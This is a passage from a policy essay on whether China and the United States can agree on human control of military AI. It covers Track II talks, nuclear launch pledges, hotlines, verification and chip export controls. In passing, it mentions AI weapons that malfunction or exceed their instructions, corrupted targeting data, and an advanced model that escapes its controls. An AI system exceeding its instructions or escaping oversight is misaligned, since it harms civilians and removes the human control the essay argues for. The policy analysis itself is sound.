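| How many countries must agree? | The few with nuclear weapons | Many, because the technology spreads easily |
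| Is the line clear? | Fairly clear: a person must order the launch | Unclear: an officer may have two seconds or two hours to check |
| Can others see a violation? | Probably not before it is too late | Sometimes, from what the weapon does |

So a rule on nuclear launch may be easy to agree on but almost impossible to check. Qi's theory helps explain why the two sides might agree, because both can recognise the danger. Recognising the danger wouldn't help either side detect violations, though, so the rule would depend mostly on each government's own fear of letting a machine start a nuclear war.

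Most successful arms limits in the past covered weapons that armies could do without. Simple bans also lasted better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others. States tried to set conditional rules for submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, but these collapsed during the world wars. Many proposed rules for AI are also conditional, because "no AI" is far less clear than "no gas". They may work better in peacetime, when a commander has less to gain by breaking them.

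Of the Chinese scholars, Zhu Rongsheng and his co-authors come closest to accepting the case for limited rules. They would rather start with particular situations than wait for a general definition of autonomous weapons. In one example they imagine, an AI weapon attacks troops near a dam, and the dam collapses and drowns civilians downstream. States could agree to prevent such attacks. Everyone would see the collapse, so the victims would know something had gone wrong without seeing the weapon's code, though they might need the code to prove who or what had chosen the target.

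The same paper gives a harder example. A country could secretly corrupt an enemy's data so that its own military bases appear to be civilian buildings. The paper leaves it to other scholars and policymakers to work out how anyone could verify a rule against this.

Ding and Jiang say that information sharing or verification is indispensable, but they also accept limited rules without inspectors. They want China and the United States to promise not to use immature technology and not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear systems. Qi likewise expects rivals to cooperate on nuclear risks despite their distrust, but does not explain how they would verify each other's compliance.

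These scholars know the Western work on the subject. In *自主武器如何变革未来战争*, on how autonomous weapons may change war, Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) reviewed a book on these weapons by Paul Scharre, who also co-wrote the CNAS study. They found the book a useful reference but thought his standpoint and views had limits. Ding and Jiang cite a later article by Scharre and his CNAS co-author, but they use it to show that having many participants makes agreement harder. Scharre and his co-author are more hopeful about a few countries agreeing on one clear limit.

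## What could China and the United States agree on by themselves?

China and the United States could agree on some limits without a wider treaty. Their leaders have already said that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries have proposed further steps, such as a hotline for AI accidents, advance notice of drone exercises, exchanges about testing and a broader nuclear pledge. Most of these require little inspection, but they would achieve little unless both governments defined "human control" and answered each other's calls on the hotline.

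### Seven years of unofficial talks

Many of the proposals come from people in the Track II talks that Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have held since October 2019. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation supports the talks, said they grew out of his fear of an "untrammeled arms race to the death", according to a Brookings transcript (2025).

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued for such talks on the grounds that countries will inevitably turn AI into weapons and so need to find a way to govern it. She sets aside the complete ban that campaigners want, and any government could use her argument as an excuse to build more weapons. But she is realistic about the two militaries, neither of which shows any sign of giving up AI.

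The two teams had met nine times by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The Chinese team included "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The teams set up one working group on terminology and another to simulate typical military uses of AI, look for risks and suggest emergency procedures.

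The terminology working group made slow progress. The Chinese proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 in common. In September 2023 the two sides still planned a joint glossary, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023), but they later published separate ones. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Separate glossaries may be more useful than a joint one, because a definition vague enough for both sides to accept could have hidden their disagreements.

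It is unclear how much the talks influence governments. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by five Chinese scholars. One of the five, Qi Haotian, writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact". Chinese and American experts warned years ago that cyberattacks could disrupt the systems that control nuclear weapons, but Jiang says their points did not appear in any policy the two governments adopted.

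### Which danger should come first?

In 2025, members of both teams published an exchange about which military uses of AI to govern first. It opens with a proposal by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a crisis involving AI into four phases: a cause, an action, its effects and a response. For example, a drone's software fails, the drone rams a fishing boat, the crew drown and their government sends warships. If those warships also rely on AI, another failure could start the cycle again.

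Governments can't deal with every possible cause of a crisis at once, so Sisson suggests they could rank uses of AI by the number of scenarios in which each might start one, by how soon each will be ready for service, or by how many civilians each would harm. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of ranking method matters.

| Use of AI | Foreseeable ways to start a crisis | Years until ready | Civilians a serious failure could kill |
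|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that follow foreign ships | 12 | 1 | 100 |
| Software that answers cyberattacks | 20 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Software that advises on nuclear launch | 4 | 8 | 10 million |

If governments rank the technologies by the number of scenarios, the cyber software comes first. If they rank them by readiness, the drones come first, and if they rank them by harm, the nuclear software does.

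Sisson also considers the usual measure of risk, which multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness. Suppose the drones have a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people, and the nuclear software has a one-in-a-million chance of an error that kills 10 million. Each would cause an average of 10 deaths a year. But if the chance of the nuclear error is really one in a thousand, its average rises to 10,000. Sisson says there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities.

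She sees no reason to trust one ranking more than another, but doesn't think this uncertainty justifies doing nothing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS suggests starting with systems that are nearly ready while watching for sudden advances in others. This is sensible, though each government may favour the ranking that most restrains its rival. Beijing might want to start with limits on software that finds mobile missiles, and Washington with limits on drone swarms near Taiwan.

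Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same centre, thinks the two countries have to ease the security dilemma before they can make much progress. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". She wants both governments to stop treating the competition as a struggle for survival. She also wants them to define the sensitive areas in which they can't cooperate, stop adding to them, and work together on less sensitive subjects such as AI safety principles.

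Xiao is right that suspicion can ruin a technically sound proposal. But she also praises the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which the two presidents agreed on while their governments deeply distrusted each other. That suggests some agreements can come before trust and perhaps help to build it. Xiao calls Sisson's ranking a constructive place to begin, so she and Sisson mainly disagree about how much the next meeting could achieve.

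Xiao also treats the lack of reliable probabilities as part of the security dilemma, but it is a separate problem, because close allies would find it just as hard to estimate how often untried software will fail.

### What the experts proposed in 2026

Sisson and Jiang published separate American and Chinese proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the proposals.

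Sisson wants only people to have the authority to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be hijacked, and the country under attack would struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered it.

Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two countries to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants them to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

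Both sets of proposals would still allow some dangerous attacks. Suppose an American general orders a cyberattack on the computers that carry orders to Chinese missile crews. Sisson's rule would allow this because a person started the attack, and Jiang's rule against autonomous attacks wouldn't cover it. Jiang and Ding had already suggested a broader promise, which Jiang repeated in May. It would rule out any attack by either country on the AI in the other's nuclear command systems.

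China would probably value that promise highly, because its missiles can retaliate only if their crews receive the order. The United States might have to give up part of a strategy that Jiang notes it has long pursued. This "left-of-launch" strategy aims to disable enemy missiles before they fire, partly through cyberattacks on their command systems.

The June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues contains only Chinese proposals. Sun thinks China and the United States should build on principles they already share instead of rushing into detailed military talks. They could ask Britain, France and Russia to accept human control of nuclear weapons, then extend the principle to other powerful strategic systems. Long Kun and Xu Nengwu wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command, but Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic and would instead divide nuclear operations into steps and look for the risks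 in each.

In the same report, Qi says that during an AI incident, officials should tell each other when it happened, what it affected, how sure they are of who caused it, whether they see signs of deception, and what they have done to contain it. Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua CISS, worries about faked videos and wants the two governments to have a few hours to consult each other before either responds politically to a major incident involving AI-generated material.

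Neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals when Reuters reported on them. Within two weeks, though, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents. The experts may have influenced this, or officials may already have been discussing the idea.

### What the leaders have said

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2023 to begin government talks on AI, and officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in Lima that November. After Donald Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China raised AI there as an area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and held no follow-up talks, according to CNAS (2026).

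The official process resumed in 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the Lima and September statements, and the CISS report describes the May agreement.

| Meeting | Wording | Origin of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | White House account |
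| Beijing, May 2026 | "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI" | CISS report |
| Washington, September 2026 | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | White House fact sheet |
| Washington, September 2026 | "AI must be kept under human control" | Chinese government account |

"SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of SI, with the next exchange due by November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, but the passages Lonergan quotes from it don't mention an incident channel. The two governments will need to agree on what counts as an incident. An American official might reserve the phrase "SI incident" for an advanced model that escapes its controls, while a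 Chinese officer might want to use the channel for a simple drone that has lost its radio link.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

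The first version covers every military decision AI makes, including a drone's choice of which truck to hit, while the last covers only the start of a major operation. Under the last version, a general could order an invasion and then let 10,000 drones choose their own targets, because a person was involved in starting the invasion.

China's account is different again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi told Trump the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as something they agreed on, and doesn't mention military decisions.

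No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The presidents may well have said something close to what Bessent reported, but an American commander can't tell from a television interview what he is no longer allowed to do, and a Chinese commander has even less information. The Lima statement is narrower but firmer, because it names one decision and the White House published it.

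Xinhua reports that the two sides committed in writing to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In China, "strategic stability" often means good overall relations, so the plan may deal mainly with trade, drugs and Taiwan. Americans who expect it to cover nuclear weapons could be disappointed.

### What would "human control" require?

A useful agreement would have to say which decisions it covers. Even the Lima statement is less clear on this than it looks. It mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, describes it as meaning that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a nuclear launch, which includes the steps that follow a president's order. Under the statement's wording, if a president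 ordered a nuclear strike and software then chose which missiles to fire at which cities, his government could say it had kept its word.

Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington note that AI can also influence the decision before a president makes it, by processing early-warning data or even choosing targets. A fuller pledge would list the steps that a person must carry out, such as confirming a warning, choosing targets and ordering a launch.

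In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, makes a clearer proposal for conventional weapons. He suggests that during routine peacetime encounters, no weapon on either side should fire unless a person authorises it. This would cover the situations in which an American destroyer and a Chinese drone are most likely to meet. It would not apply in wartime, which makes it easier to accept but limits what it can prevent once fighting starts.

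The agreement would also need to give people enough time to judge each target. Sun warns that many supposedly supervised systems reduce the person's role to formal approval. If a rule required an officer to examine each target for at least 20 seconds, one officer could approve at most three a minute. A swarm that found 60 targets in a minute would then need 20 officers or have to wait. Few militaries would accept that delay in a war, but they might accept it in peacetime, with an exception for shooting down incoming missiles.

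Time helps only if the officer has useful information. He learns much less from a screen that shows only "hostile, 94 per cent" than from one that also shows the camera image, the ship's course and the reason for the warning. The Chinese and American definitions of "meaningful human control" could complement each other. Tsinghua CISS lists the points at which a person should confirm what the system is doing. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes what that person should know, and also requires a tested weapon and a properly trained operator. A joint rule could apply the American standard at each point where the Chinese definition calls for confirmation.

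The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the other country needs a way to know that a person was in control. Sun says this control must be "demonstrable". After an incident, for example, a navy could hand over a record of what its officer saw, when he saw it and when he gave the order. The navy could forge this record, but its rival could check the times against its own radar data. The record would not show how the navy would use the same weapon in a war.

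The two countries haven't settled these questions even for nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), a report from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states still lack a shared understanding of phrases such as "human in the loop". Talks between officials who know how the systems work could make progress on this, and in May 2026 CNAS proposed that Washington and Beijing begin them.

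### What each step would need

Lonergan argues that the steps announced in September are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures are voluntary and are meant to make rivals easier to understand, so that accidents and misunderstandings are less likely to lead to war. They don't limit either country's weapons or involve inspectors, but some still require more trust than others.

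| Measure | What each side has to trust | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | That the other will answer, and honestly | Some of the facts, using its own sensors |
| Notice of exercises | That the notice isn't cover for an attack | The place, the time and the number of drones |
| Shared testing practice | That the other won't exploit what it learns | Whether a method works, by trying it |
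| Nuclear pledge | That the other will keep its word in secret systems | Almost nothing before a launch |

Dong describes how slow diplomacy could be without a hotline. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in June 1963 and first used it formally during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. Dong says the link settled no major dispute, but more than once gave leaders a few extra hours to think.

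AI could leave China and the United States only minutes to react. If one country's defensive software set off a cyber clash, its government could use Jiang's hotline to tell the other that the software's response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, AsiaOne reports.

Many Americans doubt that anyone in Beijing would pick up the phone, because China refused to take calls about its balloon in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says the problem is also bureaucratic. Low-ranking Chinese officers can't act on their own, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

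Qi's short list of facts could partly solve this problem. If the leaders approved the list in advance, a duty officer could report a drone's lost link without waiting for a political decision. The two militaries could practise this every month, and Washington would soon learn whether Beijing answered. But practice calls are weaker evidence than real ones, because a government may refuse to talk in a crisis to show its anger.

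Callers may also lie. A government that had ordered an attack could claim it was an accident to delay the response, so the other side would have to check the message against its own evidence. Kahl also warns that someone could use AI to imitate an official's voice. He wants the two countries to agree on ways to verify messages and to promise never to fake each other's communications.

Advance notice of exercises requires less trust. China might announce that 200 drones will train in a certain part of the East China Sea for two days. American satellites and ships could check the location and roughly count the drones, though they couldn't inspect the software. If a drone then flew towards an American ship, the captain would have one more reason to suspect an accident.

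Kahl would have both sides report afterwards on the safety lessons they had learned. Sun would go further and require countries to give notice before deploying AI systems. Two secretive militaries would find that much harder to accept, because it could reveal a new weapon before a war. Notice of large exercises is the easiest of these measures to begin with, because it reveals little that a rival wouldn't soon see anyway.

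Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange testing principles and documents but not code, and Qi thinks limited sharing may eventually be possible. For example, if American engineers found that spraying water on a camera reveals errors that ordinary tests miss, Chinese engineers could try this on their own drones without having to trust the Americans. This might prevent an accident that would harm both countries.

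But each side would be helping its rival build better weapons. It might also reveal its own weaknesses, since a navy that describes a special test for glare has probably had trouble with glare. The two countries could start with methods for defensive or support systems, or with the back-up systems and emergency off switches that Jiang suggests discussing. They could also agree on categories for recording failures, as Kahl and Sun propose, without handing over the records.

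Trump and Xi could repeat the nuclear pledge in the Lima statement with almost no military disadvantage, though neither side could verify the other's compliance. The pledge would then have the support of presidents from both American parties.

Broader pledges, such as a promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, would be harder to put into practice. Each country might eventually find an intruder in its systems but would struggle to prove who sent it. Many of these systems also serve conventional forces, and Jiang admits that the two sides would have to work out how to distinguish the most dangerous targets from others.

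Jiang also proposes a ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned vehicles. It would start in hotspots such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea and might later become a global treaty. The ban would be hard to verify, because a foreign navy could see an unmanned submarine on the surface but not whether its torpedo was nuclear. In a reply to Sisson, Sun also notes that it is often technically impossible to tell nuclear delivery systems from conventional ones.

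One of Jiang's proposals requires no trust. Each country could review its own nuclear systems for faults that might cause an accidental launch and share only the lessons it was willing to discuss. Jiang acknowledges that his measures together fall far short of "credible and verifiable assurances", but thinks doing nothing would make the security dilemma worse.

The two governments would also have to involve their armed forces, because a promise about drones has little effect until it reaches the officers who fly them. Bessent, a finance official, has been the main American voice on the recent agreements, and China's Foreign Ministry handles AI through its arms control department.

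### Can they cooperate while fighting over chips?

American export controls stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips. Xiao writes that China sees these controls as an attempt to contain it and deny it legitimate technological progress, and that the resulting mistrust has left far less room for cooperation. The Chinese government argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

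Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The presidents left the dispute unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes another disagreement on the day of the meeting.

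Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants both safety rules and a permanent advantage. An American could reply that selling China better chips would help the PLA build the systems that worry both countries.

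The chip controls have not prevented every agreement. They were already in force when Biden and Xi met in Lima, and the two countries kept talking throughout 2026. The controls probably most hinder proposals that require openness about technology, such as shared testing, because China would hesitate to reveal a weakness in its software to a country trying to slow its progress. A hotline or notice of a military exercise would reveal much less, so both could continue during a dispute over chips.

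Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish one sentence, in Chinese and English, stating which military decisions a person must make.
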